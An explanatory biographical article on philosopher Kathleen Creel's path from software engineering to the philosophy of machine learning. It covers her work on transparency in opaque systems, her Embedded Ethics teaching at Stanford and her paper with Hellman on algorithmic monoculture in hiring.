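# Kathleen Creel's career: from software engineering to the philosophy of machine learning

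## How did a software engineer come to the philosophy of science?

Kathleen Creel is a philosopher who studies machine learning, the practice of building a computer program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. She has been an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Michigan since 25 August 2026. Her first degree was in computer science and philosophy, and she worked as a software engineer before graduate school. Most of the dates below come from her curriculum vitae, but the date of her move to Michigan comes from *Creel from Northeastern to Michigan*, a notice on Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers.

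| Date | Place | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Williams College, Massachusetts | BA in computer science and in philosophy |
| 2010–2011 | MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Massachusetts | Software engineer |
| 2015 | Simon Fraser University, British Columbia | MA in philosophy |
| 2020 | University of Pittsburgh | PhD in history and philosophy of science |
| 2020–2022 | Stanford University | Postdoctoral fellow, teaching ethics inside computer science courses |
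| 2022–2026 | Northeastern University, Boston | Assistant professor of philosophy and computer science |
| From 25 August 2026 | University of Michigan | Associate professor of philosophy |

She lists no job or degree between 2011 and her master's, but in April 2014 she gave a conference talk as a member of Simon Fraser's philosophy department.

### Williams College and Lincoln Laboratory

Creel took computing seriously as a student at Williams. *Computer Science Department*, part of Williams College's science report for 2007, lists her as one of seven Class of 1960 Scholars in Computer Science in 2006–07, three years before she graduated. The scholars went to special events with that year's visiting speaker, Terrence Masson, a maker of visual effects for films and video games. In 2009 she won a National Science Foundation scholarship to attend the Grace Hopper Conference for Women in Computing.

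She explained what had drawn her to both subjects much later, in *Kathleen Creel* (2022), a profile by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. She said that both use logic and analysis to reduce "the blooming, buzzing confusion" of the world to something manageable. (The phrase comes from the psychologist and philosopher William James, who used it for what a baby perceives.) She also liked that both gave her necessary truths, ones that could not have been otherwise, about things in the world she cared about. Mathematics is full of such truths, but most facts about the world could have been different. Programming can connect the two. For example, a computer scientist can prove that a sorting procedure will put any list in order, and then run it on an actual list of hospital patients.

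After college she expected to be a software engineer and to leave philosophy behind. She went to Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that MIT runs for the US Department of Defense. The laboratory grew out of wartime radar research and was founded in 1951 to develop an air defence system for the United States. Its first project produced the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, the first large computerised command-and-control network, and the laboratory later expanded into space surveillance and satellite communication, according to the encyclopedia article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory*.

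Creel's team was developing next-generation satellite terminals, the equipment on the user's side of a satellite link, as she recalled in *Outgoing Postdoc Spotlight*, a profile from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, the Stanford centre that co-hosted her fellowship. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Ian DeTore* profiles an engineer who works there now, whose programs take in live measurements from communication devices, process the raw binary data and display the results for other engineers. This is DeTore's work rather than Creel's, but it gives some idea of how many layers can sit between a radio signal and a person looking at a screen.

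The size of the codebase, the full body of a program's source code, made a lasting impression on her. In her words, "no one person could keep the whole codebase in their mind". Large engineering projects normally divide the work, so that each engineer knows one part well and relies on a description of how the other parts should behave. This usually works, but it leaves nobody who understands the whole system, which the user depends on.

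### The questions she took away

Creel remembers asking herself what we would need to know about such a system to feel that it was trustworthy and reliable. She also remembers asking what about transparency is "epistemically valuable", that is, how seeing into a system adds to our knowledge.

Trusting a system is different from understanding it, though the two are easily confused. Most people trust a lift without knowing anything about its brakes, because lifts have a good record and inspectors check them. If a good record is enough for trust, it isn't obvious what a look inside adds. Plausibly, a record covers only the conditions the system has already met, while someone who knows the mechanism can sometimes predict how it will behave in new ones, and can repair it when it fails. But transparency then has to mean more than access, because every engineer on a project may be free to open every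 file and still be unable to predict what the whole system will do. So anyone who demands that a system be transparent has to say what they want to know and why.

All of this comes from Creel's recollections in 2022, when she was leaving Stanford, more than ten years after her job at Lincoln Laboratory, which lasted about a year. By then she had published on transparency, and that research may naturally have influenced her memory. The accounts differ a little. In the McCoy Center's profile, the problem is the size of the software. Melissa De Witte's Stanford News article, *How a new program at Stanford is embedding ethics into computer science*, describes it in terms of artificial intelligence, with Creel wondering how people can know that such tools reliably supplement or replace human judgment. The version about size is probably closer to the job, since a satellite terminal raises that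 problem whether or not it contains any AI.

Creel is consistent about why she returned to philosophy. She enjoyed the daily puzzles of engineering, but she wanted to work out how individual puzzles fit into a wider picture of what we know and what we ought to do, which she thinks is what philosophers do best. She told Stanford HAI more plainly that she missed philosophy. She also made the practical argument that computer scientists can borrow the tools philosophers have spent a very long time developing for thinking about trust and explanation, instead of inventing them again.

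### Machine learning and opacity

The satellite software was hard to understand because there was so much of it. Machine learning can make a program hard to understand for a reason other than size, and Creel's research came to focus on programs of this kind.

Consider the photo app on a phone. The owner types "dog" and the app brings up the pictures with dogs in them. No programmer wrote a rule for recognising a dog, and it's doubtful that anyone could. Engineers instead collect a great many photographs, $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on, each with a correct label $y$, say 1 for a dog and 0 for no dog. They choose a formula $f$ that turns a photograph into a number and contains a very large quantity of adjustable values, called weights and written $w$. Training the program means searching for the weights that make the total error on the collected examples as small as possible:

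$$\sum_i \left(y_i - f_w(x_i)\right)^2$$

Scientists have long fitted curves to measurements in this way. The notes for *Philosophy of Science* (2022), a course in the University of Pittsburgh department where Creel took her doctorate, compare the two procedures. Both commonly use the sum of squared differences. In a neural network, the type of formula behind most recent machine learning, $f$ is a chain of simpler functions, each taking the output of the one before. A method called back propagation starts from the error at the end of the chain and works backwards to find how each weight should change.

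The finished app works well, but suppose it files a picture of a sheepskin rug under "dog" and the owner asks why. The engineers can print out every weight and intermediate number that led to the answer, but they still can't give a reason, because the weights don't come with labels such as "ear" or "fur". They can't explain the app's correct answers either. Philosophers call this opacity, meaning that the users of a system, and sometimes even its makers, cannot fully know how it works.

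In a conventional codebase, somebody wrote each line for a purpose, and a patient reader can in principle work out what it was. Nobody chose the individual weights in the photo app for a purpose, so there is none to find. Secrecy is a separate problem. Creel's students at Stanford told her that online exam software had flagged them for cheating, sometimes because of a glitch, and that they couldn't find out why because the technology was proprietary. The company could fix that part of the problem by opening its files, but opening the photo app's files would only give its owner the numbers the engineers already have.

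### Simon Fraser and the turn to history and philosophy of science

Creel took her master's degree at Simon Fraser University, near Vancouver, where the philosophy department offers no doctorate. The university describes the master's programme as preparation for doctoral study elsewhere, and also as a place for students who are not yet sure academic philosophy is for them. That would suit someone coming from an engineering job, though Creel has not said this is why she chose it.

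The best evidence of what she worked on there is the abstract of "Machine Learning as Experiment", a talk she gave at a conference in April 2014. The abstract appears in the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Philosophy of Scientific Experimentation 4 (PSX4)* (2014), and the talk is the earliest on her curriculum vitae. The abstract is a useful check on her published recollections of Lincoln Laboratory because it predates them by eight years.

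She describes machine learning there as a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with algorithms "which can improve their performance at tasks over time". She argues against a philosopher named McAllister, who had argued in recent papers that patterns in data are meaningless. If he is right, finding patterns in a large dataset does not in itself reveal anything about the world. Creel replies with James Bogen and James Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena. Their best-known example is the melting point of lead. Thermometer readings are data, and they vary between trials because of impurities and faults in the instrument. The melting point is the phenomenon, a stable fact that scientists infer from the readings, though no single reading need match it. Creel claims that machine learning can get from data to phenomena, and to a broader range of phenomena than traditional methods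 can.

Her main case is genetic programming, in which the text of the program itself changes. The researcher starts with a collection of similar programs and a defined goal. Pairs of programs combine to produce new ones, each with elements of both "parents" and some random variation. Over many repetitions, the programs get better at the task. Creel thought this would help when researchers know so little about how to solve a problem that their guesses would only contaminate the search, or when the dataset is too big for anyone to keep everything that matters in their head. In these cases, she proposed running the process twice, first to find out which variables matter and then to find the best values for them. This would let researchers start out neutral about the details of their model and escape some of their own habits.

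This neutrality seems open to doubt, because somebody has to set the goal the programs improve towards and decide what counts as a variable, and old habits can influence either choice. Creel claims only initial neutrality about the details of the model, which is easier to defend.

The claim that machine learning is a form of experimentation is more contentious. Experimenters usually interfere with something to see what happens. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, made the ability to intervene in a system central to his abstract for the same conference. A program that searches through records from the Large Hadron Collider, one of Creel's examples of a massive dataset, changes nothing in the collider. Creel could answer that the researcher varies the programs and observes the results, but then the experiment seems to be on the programs, and she would need a further argument to connect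 it to nature. Other speakers at the meeting also discussed experiment. The Center for Philosophy of Science programme lists Sherri Roush directly after Creel, speaking on why experiment gives better knowledge than simulation.

The abstract partly supports her later memories. In it, about three years after the satellite job, she already describes information too large for one mind. But in 2014 she gave this as a reason for using machine learning, whereas in 2022 she remembered the size of the software as a reason to worry about trust. The master's degree seems to have added a question about science: when does a pattern that a computer has found tell us something true about the world? Creel also kept her connection with the department after the degree. According to an announcement by Simon Fraser University, she took part in a 2019 symposium in Oslo with Holly Andersen of Simon Fraser and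 the bioinformatician Anders Krabberød, on using big data to study organisms that can't be grown in a laboratory. Her paper was about finding patterns in noisy genetic data.

From Simon Fraser she went to Pittsburgh for a doctorate in history and philosophy of science (HPS), which studies how science produces knowledge by examining its history and reasoning. Simon Fraser University's *Placement Record* lists her areas of study as philosophy of science and history. In a short biography for the Social Trends Institute, which mentions only her first two degrees, she describes an interest in both machine learning for pattern recognition and early modern philosophy and science, especially the Scottish Enlightenment.

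The 2014 conference gives a fair picture of the work people do in HPS. One speaker discussed the experiments of William Harvey, the seventeenth-century physician who worked out the circulation of the blood. John Norton, of the Pittsburgh department, asked whether the rule that experiments should be repeatable is a principle of logic. Nora Mills Boyd, from the same department, examined tests of the equivalence principle, an idea central to Einstein's theory of gravity. In one of these tests, physicists bounce laser pulses off reflectors on the Moon, aiming to measure its distance to within a millimetre. They must correct for tides in the solid Earth, the pull of asteroids and the expansion of the reflectors in the heat. Another group had to allow for ground water in a hillside near its laboratory and for passing traffic. Boyd asked what we can learn about Einstein's theory from results that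 have been corrected in these ways.

That is close to what Creel remembers asking about the satellite software. In both cases people rely on the output of a long chain of steps, and the philosopher asks what they must know about those steps to be justified in doing so. HPS already had methods for asking this about telescopes and thermometers. Creel asked it about computers in a first publication that distinguishes three forms of knowledge about opaque systems.

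## What did she work out at Pittsburgh about opaque computer systems?

Creel defended her dissertation, *Opening the Black Box*, on 18 September 2020, and the University of Pittsburgh archived it in January 2021. It is 139 pages long and has three parts. She begins with the ways people can learn about an opaque system. She then asks how to explain the success of deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Finally, she asks what abilities a computer would need to do science on its own.

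The committee's chair was Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics who works mainly on condensed matter, roughly the physics of solids and liquids. One puzzle in that field is why engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without knowing where its atoms are. The dissertation's second part raises a similar puzzle about neural networks. The other members were Sandra Mitchell, Mazviita Chirimuuta, David Danks of Carnegie Mellon University and James Woodward, whose distinction between data and phenomena Creel had used in her 2014 talk.

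### The case against settling for a black box

The first part became a journal article. Creel posted a preprint in November 2019, after *Philosophy of Science* had accepted the paper, so she wrote it as a doctoral student. It appeared in 2020 and won that year's Ernest Nagel Early-Career Scholar Essay Award from the Philosophy of Science Association. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes it as one of the landmark contributions on opacity.

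In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel starts with the Large Hadron Collider. Its detectors register about 600 million particle collisions a second, and the software discards all but 100 or so. Physicists there were considering neural networks for the sorting, a change that some physicists called "a nightmare". The networks were faster, but nobody could reconstruct why they had kept one collision and dropped another.

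Some philosophers thought scientists would have to accept this opacity. Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity to philosophy, argued in 2004 that where opacity can't be removed, scientists should treat the computation as a black box and improve it by trial and error. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that no method could make some climate models transparent in the sense they cared about. This attitude is a form of instrumentalism because it treats the system as an instrument and judges it by its results.

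Creel agrees that a record of success matters, but she thinks it's too early to give up on transparency. She points out that scientists, programmers and the public all want it. Doctors, for example, often refuse to use diagnostic software that gives no reasons, even when it has been shown to reduce errors. This demand doesn't settle much by itself, because an explanation can win trust without being true. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) gives the example of Amazon, which can test which explanation of a recommendation makes shoppers trust it more, whether or not the explanation describes how the software works.

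Creel argues that people are right to want transparency, for two reasons. On some leading accounts, explaining something means identifying its parts and how they produce the result, which nobody can do from inputs and outputs alone. Transparency also helps people find artifacts, which are results that the designers neither expected nor wanted. Often people can check a computation only with more computation, so it helps to be able to look at the process.

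The argument from artifacts seems the stronger one, because a fault in the program matters whatever one thinks about explanation. Understanding a climate program, by contrast, is at best a step towards explaining the weather, since the parts of the program aren't the parts of the climate.

### Functional, structural and run transparency

Creel is interested in the opacity that computer systems can have even for skilled people with full access to them. She distinguishes three forms of transparency that can reduce it.

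**Functional transparency** is "knowledge of the algorithmic functioning of the whole", which means knowing the high-level rules the program follows to turn an input into an output. Climate models can lose it through kludges, local fixes that programmers add to make the model run and not for any reason to do with the climate. After enough kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm described in its documentation.

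**Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, so knowing the algorithm doesn't tell anyone how a particular program works. Reading the code isn't enough either, because one must also understand how its pieces work together to produce the result. This is roughly the knowledge that nobody had of the satellite software as a whole. Creel's example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project whose scientists implemented the same model in two standard software packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists hadn't known about.

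**Run transparency** is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, making the output wrong even if the algorithm and the code are both faultless.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Humphreys had expected that someone who could follow a program step by step would understand its algorithm, and he imagined slowing the computation until a human could examine every step. Creel replies that speed isn't the problem, since even a simple sum runs too fast to watch, but anyone can read the log afterwards. A complex program may have more steps than a person could check in a lifetime, and even someone who checked them all might not see how they interact.

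*Contextual Trust* (2023) suggests that source code can sometimes also give an acceptable description of the algorithm. That must be true of a ten-line sorting program. But Creel claims only that there is no necessary connection, so easy cases like this don't refute her.

### One image classifier, three kinds of knowledge

One of her examples, a neural network that labels photographs, shows how the three forms differ. She introduces neural networks through the perceptron, a very simple one from the 1950s. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and returns 1 if the total is over a threshold $\theta$:

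$$\sum_i w_i x_i > \theta$$

Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it computes "or". In this case, anyone who knows the weights and threshold can work out the rule.

Suppose a network with thousands of artificial neurons labels a photograph "dumbbell". Someone with the weights and the photograph could still calculate the label, at least in a smaller network, and in this sense they know how the code works. But as with the photo app, they can't tell from the numbers why the network produced that label, so they lack functional transparency. The engineers know the algorithm that trained the network, but not the one it learned. Knowing the learned algorithm would let them predict how the network would label a photograph of a bare arm.

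Google researchers found out about the arms another way. They started with an image of random noise, made two randomly altered versions of it and checked which one the network rated as closer to "dumbbell". They repeated this many times. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps lifting them, apparently because the training photographs had mostly shown dumbbells in use. Nobody could have learned this from the code or the learning algorithm, so Creel counts the discovery as a gain in run transparency.

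The researchers regarded the arms as an artifact. Creel points out that this was a judgment, since people make dumbbells to lift them, and an arm might reasonably belong to the concept. The pictures also didn't show which neurons to change. Researchers with this problem usually retrain the network, perhaps here with more photographs of dumbbells on their own.

Her classification of the case is open to question. The pictures also show which features the network responds to, which sounds like part of its algorithm, so they seem to add functional transparency too. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) applies her scheme differently again. It holds that deep networks lack structural transparency because it isn't clear how the weights realise the algorithm the network has learned. The three forms are probably easier to tell apart in programs that people wrote, where somebody had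 an algorithm in mind before coding it.

Creel expected some of this. She says in a footnote that functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the algorithm it produces, and she invites others to subdivide her categories. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) in effect does so by using a separate term for our inability to understand how a network learns.

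### When partial transparency is enough

Complete transparency may be impossible for large systems, but Creel argues that one form, or even part of one, can be enough for a particular task. Her main example is LIME, a method that computer scientists developed for explaining single decisions. Suppose a neural network $f$ diagnoses a patient with flu. LIME makes many slightly altered versions $z$ of the patient's record, runs the network on each, and looks for a simple formula $g$ that gives nearly the same answers. It does this by making the following sum small, while keeping the number of symptoms in $g$ low:

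$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\left(f(z) - g(z)\right)^2$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the real record. The doctor gets a short list, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue.

Creel counts LIME's explanation as a partial form of functional transparency. It shows the doctor which features mattered in this decision, and it can expose odd correlations, such as toe injuries counting towards a diagnosis of short-sightedness. A printout of the network's steps would be useless to the doctor, but the people who maintain the network might want one, and LIME would be of little use to them.

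A defendant with a high risk score for reoffending needs run transparency, which includes knowing how the data was collected. If the score relies on past arrests, and the police arrest some racial groups more often for the same crimes, the data is biased. Creel's Stanford profile describes her approach to transparency as pragmatist, which fits because the form to look for depends on the purpose.

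Creel acknowledges that the network never uses LIME's simple formula, which she calls an "ersatz explanation". It's a little odd to call the result transparency. The doctor learns something true about how the network behaves for patients similar to this one, but not how it reached the diagnosis.

### Which details can be ignored?

The second part of the dissertation sets a stricter standard for explanations of this kind. It draws on the renormalization group, a method from Batterman's field for finding which small-scale details matter at larger scales.

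Physicists can model a magnet as a grid of atoms, each pointing up or down. They divide the grid into blocks of nine, replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of its atoms do, and work out the rules for the coarser grid. As they repeat this procedure, some differences between materials shrink. If every round halves a difference, ten rounds reduce it to $(1/2)^{10}$, about a thousandth of its original size. Physicists call the details that shrink this way irrelevant. This helps explain why a magnet and a fluid, made of quite different atoms, can follow the same mathematical laws near certain transitions.

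Creel uses the analogy to choose between two strategies for explaining why deep learning works. The coarse-graining strategy, named after this kind of averaging, implies that highlighting the most influential parts of an input will mislead people unless they also know why the other parts are irrelevant and why small changes to the input don't change the output.

A saliency map highlights the parts of a photograph that contributed most to its label. If the map highlights an arm and a dumbbell, it doesn't explain why the wall behind them shouldn't matter, though a viewer will naturally assume that it doesn't. The map also doesn't show whether a slightly different photograph would get the same label. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, cites a further problem raised by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A saliency map can be the same for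 several different labels, in which case it can't explain why the network assigned one of them. LIME's list of symptoms also highlights influential inputs, so Creel's argument seems to apply to it as well.

It's less clear how far the analogy goes. Physicists can often calculate which details of a magnet don't affect its large-scale behavior. For a neural network, someone would have to show that its layers discard detail in a comparable way. Batterman has since given talks on deep learning, in 2024 and 2025.

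### A blind man's question for automated science

The last part begins with a question that William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke in the late seventeenth century. Suppose a man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a globe by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? He would never have seen and touched anything at the same time, so he couldn't have learned to match how things look with how they feel to the touch.

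Creel applies this to automated science, in which machine learning would produce the hypotheses, design and perform the experiments, and evaluate the results. She argues that if such a system is to find patterns on its own, it must be able to recognise the same thing in different streams of data without relying on causation or correlation. For example, a system might have a set of radio recordings and a set of photographs, some of the same stars, but no record of when or where they were made. Astronomers would normally match the two by pointing both instruments at the same patch of sky, or by waiting for a flare that shows up in both, but the system would have to find another way.

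Human scientists rarely work under such conditions, so one might ask why a computer must. Perhaps it must because a system isn't really finding patterns on its own if people have to match up the data beforehand. The wider subject has grown since then. Krenn and Champion (2026) argue in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that getting from powerful tools to autonomous scientists is a philosophical challenge as well as a technical one. Creel returned to her version of the problem in a 2022 conference talk, *Machine Molyneux Problems*.

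Her use of Molyneux reflects the historical side of her training in HPS. In 2018 Creel gave conference papers on the methods of the eighteenth-century Scottish chemist Joseph Black and on the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, and won a competition for the most innovative syllabus in the history of philosophy of science. The following year she spoke about the ancient philosopher Plotinus. None of the articles on her curriculum vitae is historical, so this work suggests a broad education more than a second line of research.

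### Does opacity prevent understanding?

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asked whether scientists give up understanding when they choose an opaque model over a simple one. She thinks opacity often matters less than what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about.

Sullivan compares two neural networks. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles, and the other is supposed to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Researchers built them in much the same way and they are about equally opaque, but Sullivan thinks we can understand more from the melanoma network. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with disease, while the supposed connection between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. If she is right,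 opacity can't explain why we understand more from one network than from the other.

Creel's account can't supply the missing evidence, because someone could have all three forms of transparency for the face network and still not know whether facial structure has anything to do with sexual orientation. But transparency can show what the network is responding to, and so which claim needs evidence. Researchers using saliency maps found that the face network relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle, so more evidence about facial structure would not have helped much. Sullivan accepts that there is an internal problem of this kind, and says she has Creel's functional transparency in mind for it.

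Another of Sullivan's cases brings the two views closer together. Medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home, and a neural network was the most accurate. A more readable model trained on the same data rated asthma patients as having a very low risk of death. They survived more often, but only because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers concluded that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so they didn't use it. As Sullivan says, the problem lay in the link between the model and the world. But the researchers found it by reading a transparent model, and it came from how the data were produced, which falls under Creel's run transparency.

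Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend black boxes more directly. They draw on Creel's three forms of transparency, but argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, and its data are so sparse that many different images would fit them. Machine learning could help with the backlog, since the team published an image in 2024 from observations made in 2018. Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods provide an independent check.

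Creel's own cosmology example gives them some support, because the scientists found the errors by comparing the outputs of two packages. But somebody had to know the code to fix them. Doboszewski and Elder also find one harmful kind of opacity in black hole research. Astronomers use simulations of hot plasma to study the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and they don't fully understand why the simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A machine learning method that relied on those simulations could reproduce their faults.

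## What did she teach and study at Stanford?

Creel went to Stanford in 2020 as the first fellow of Embedded EthiCS, a programme that teaches ethics inside ordinary computer science courses. Stanford HAI (the university's AI institute), the McCoy Center and the computer science department launched it together that autumn. A member of HAI's advisory board paid for it, according to Stanford HAI's *Building an Ethical Computational Mindset* (2020). Stanford News also credits the university's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, which opened the same year.

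The model came from Harvard, where the computer scientist Barbara Grosz had taught a seminar on the design and ethics of intelligent systems. About 60 students applied for its 20 places. In 2017 she and the philosopher Alison Simmons started the first Embedded EthiCS programme with four courses and one graduate fellow. By spring 2023 it had reached 9,500 students through 47 courses, according to Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023).

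Stanford had taught computer ethics for decades. Soon after Creel arrived, a colleague sent her a 1989 newspaper clipping about the university's first course on it. But a separate course reaches only the students who take it, and can suggest that ethics can wait until the programming is done. Creel thought ethical questions came up much earlier. Computer science students learn to formulate a problem, define its variables and choose something to optimise, and she pointed out that at each step they could ask whose problem it is and who benefits from solving it.

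The plan for her first year was one course in the autumn and two in each of the next two terms. By the time she left, she had worked on nine courses, including introductory programming, probability and artificial intelligence.

### A bank with nothing to hide

CS107 teaches how computers execute programs. One assignment is a reverse-engineering puzzle in which students work out what a program does without seeing its source code. In an earlier version from Carnegie Mellon University, students imagined they were defusing a bomb, according to Stanford Embedded Ethics, the programme's public collection of teaching materials. In Chang and Zelenski's *Assignment 5*, from spring 2021, students play security experts working for a fictional campus bank. Creel revised the assignment with Nick Troccoli, who taught the course, and Brynne Hurst, a course assistant.

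Most of the work is technical. Students look for flaws in a cash machine's software and break into a vault program. In one part that needs no programming, the bank thinks somebody has obtained three months of records from the cash machine, but it isn't very worried because the records contain no names. Each line gives a long scrambled account number, a time, a transaction type and an amount, such as a $15 withdrawal at 4:54 pm on 15 February.

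The students also have a file of public posts from a social network showing where people were on campus. They must name two likely members of a club that meets on the 15th of each month and collects $15 in dues. They can look for accounts with $15 withdrawals on the 15th, then for people who posted from near the machine at those times. One match proves little, since a dozen people might have been nearby. But a customer's scrambled number never changes, so the students can check a second withdrawal, and perhaps only one of the dozen was there both times. They can then link that person's name to the account and all its activity over three months.

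Next the students advise the bank on protecting its data. Creel introduced the class to differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a database, usually by adding random noise to the information released from it. Finally, the students use one of four models of privacy to argue whether the disclosure is a violation, which isn't obvious because the customers had posted half of the evidence themselves.

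### Where to put a warehouse

CS161 is a course on designing algorithms. Creel and the professor, Aviad Rubinstein, worked with Ananya Karthik and Golrokh Emami on an assignment about a large distributor deciding where to put its warehouses and which customers should get their parcels in one day instead of two.

Students first write an algorithm that keeps costs down, given the existing demand and the routes drivers can take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company can afford one more warehouse. A northern site would bring 5,000 regular customers within one-day delivery, and a southern site 3,000 at the same cost. The algorithm chooses the north without any information about race. But when the students look at who still waits two days, they find historically redlined Black neighbourhoods. Redlining marked such neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages, which kept money out of them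 for decades. Demand there may be low partly for that reason, and an algorithm that follows demand would then add a new disadvantage to the old one.

The students then write a second algorithm that also aims at even coverage. One way to do this would be to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$C + \lambda U$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $U$ measures how uneven the coverage is, and $\lambda$ is how much the company will pay to make it more even. An algorithm can find the best sites for any given $\lambda$, but somebody has to choose $\lambda$, and leaving $U$ out amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero. Creel wanted students to see that they make a moral choice when they choose an algorithm.

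In *Ethics in ML*, written for the probability course, Piech and Creel distinguished two kinds of harm. A company can distribute a benefit unfairly, such as fast delivery, or a system can work worse for some people. Creel's students knew an example of the second kind, in which the software that supervised online exams sometimes failed to detect students with darker skin.

### Does the teaching work?

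Stanford doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of its programme. In *Tracking the ethics and technology curriculum at Stanford*, Oh quotes two students from the introductory programming course who liked the ethics assignments. One thought the questions were important but easy to forget inside a tech company. A student who took a course in Harvard's programme was less impressed. The student wrote in The Harvard Crimson that they had dashed off a 400-word answer saying that a decent engineer wouldn't choose a harmful design, and still had no idea what to do if a manager at Facebook asked for one.

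The bank and warehouse assignments seem less open to this complaint, because students have to find and address a harm that the technical problem hides. They probably do less for the student with the manager. Creel said her own students wanted help with the courage to say no, and it's hard to see how a problem set could supply much of that. Such courage would also be hard to measure. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, used a survey to study similar teaching, but a survey taken at university can't show what students will do at work.

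The programme and the fellowship have continued. Later fellows include the computer scientist Jennifer Chien, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. Chang and Zelenski still credited Creel on the bank assignment in February 2026.

### Ten employers, one algorithm

Creel's fellowship was meant half for teaching and half for research. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society contrasts her with people who debate whether AI will become conscious. She preferred to ask how machine learning can help people understand themselves and their world, and so organize their social and scientific practices better. Hiring, one of those practices, became her main example.

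In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that algorithmic monoculture can do damage even without such a shock. Even if an algorithm is more accurate than the method any one employer would otherwise use, employers as a whole may make worse decisions if they all adopt it. Creel and her co-authors were more concerned with the applicants. They also widened the term to cover similar algorithms, such as ones that different companies train on the same data.

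Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that a given person gets ten rejections is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same algorithm on the same résumés, anyone whom one employer rejects gets rejections from the other nine too, so the chance is 1 in 2. Out of 10,000 applicants, the independent employers shut out about ten people and the identical ones shut out 5,000. Each employer rejects 5,000 people in both cases, so nobody could spot the difference from one company's figures.

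The contrast is less dramatic when employers are choosier. According to Creel's Stanford profile, screening software typically removes 90 to 95% of résumés before a person reads any. If ten employers each rejected 90% of applicants independently, about 35% of applicants would be rejected by all ten, compared with 90% if the employers made identical decisions. Real employers don't decide independently, since they look for many of the same qualifications.

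### When does an arbitrary rejection wrong someone?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Creel and Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, ask what, if anything, is morally wrong with this. Creel began the project before the fellowship and presented it in Eindhoven in June 2020. An abstract appeared in March 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and the full article came out in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in 2022.

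People who lose a job to an algorithm often complain that its reasons were arbitrary. Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness is mostly the wrong thing to complain about. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A hiring method is arbitrary, in the most plausible sense, when it serves the employer's own aims badly. One mistake doesn't make it arbitrary, because every method makes mistakes.
2. Employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own aims efficiently. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being foolish, but applicants have no right to a sensible manager.
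3. So an arbitrary rejection by one employer doesn't, in itself, wrong anybody. The employer may still wrong applicants by breaking a promise about the criteria, or by rejecting them for their race, which is wrong even when it's good for business.
4. When many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, they tend to reject the same people.
5. It is a serious harm to lose a large share of one's chances in an important part of life, such as work or credit, and a harm of that size needs a justification.
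6. Employers can't justify it by their own interests if the algorithm doesn't serve those interests.
7. So arbitrary rejection across a whole sector is wrong, even though the same rejection by one employer might not be.

Machine learning makes the repetition likely because a program can learn a chance pattern in its training data. Creel and Hellman imagine data in which the few graduates of Williams College, where Creel studied, all happened to be terrible employees. The program would then turn down every Williams graduate at every company that used it. Companies that bought from rival suppliers might still reject the same people if the suppliers had trained on the same data. For example, many image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a huge public collection of labelled photographs, make the same odd mistakes. Some labelled a dragonfly on a cross-hatched lawn chair as a manhole cover with high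 confidence.

Creel and Hellman defend the claim about harm only briefly, noting that quite different moral theories would support it, including theories about freedom, the worst off and social hierarchy. They also accept that an accurate algorithm might do more harm than an employer's interests can justify, so arbitrariness plays only a small part in their argument.

It is harder to say who commits the wrong. Each employer can reply that it did only what the argument permits a single employer to do, and it may not know what software its competitors use. Perhaps this is why Creel and Hellman aim their remedies at the system. They want the state to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, and they recommend adding some randomness.

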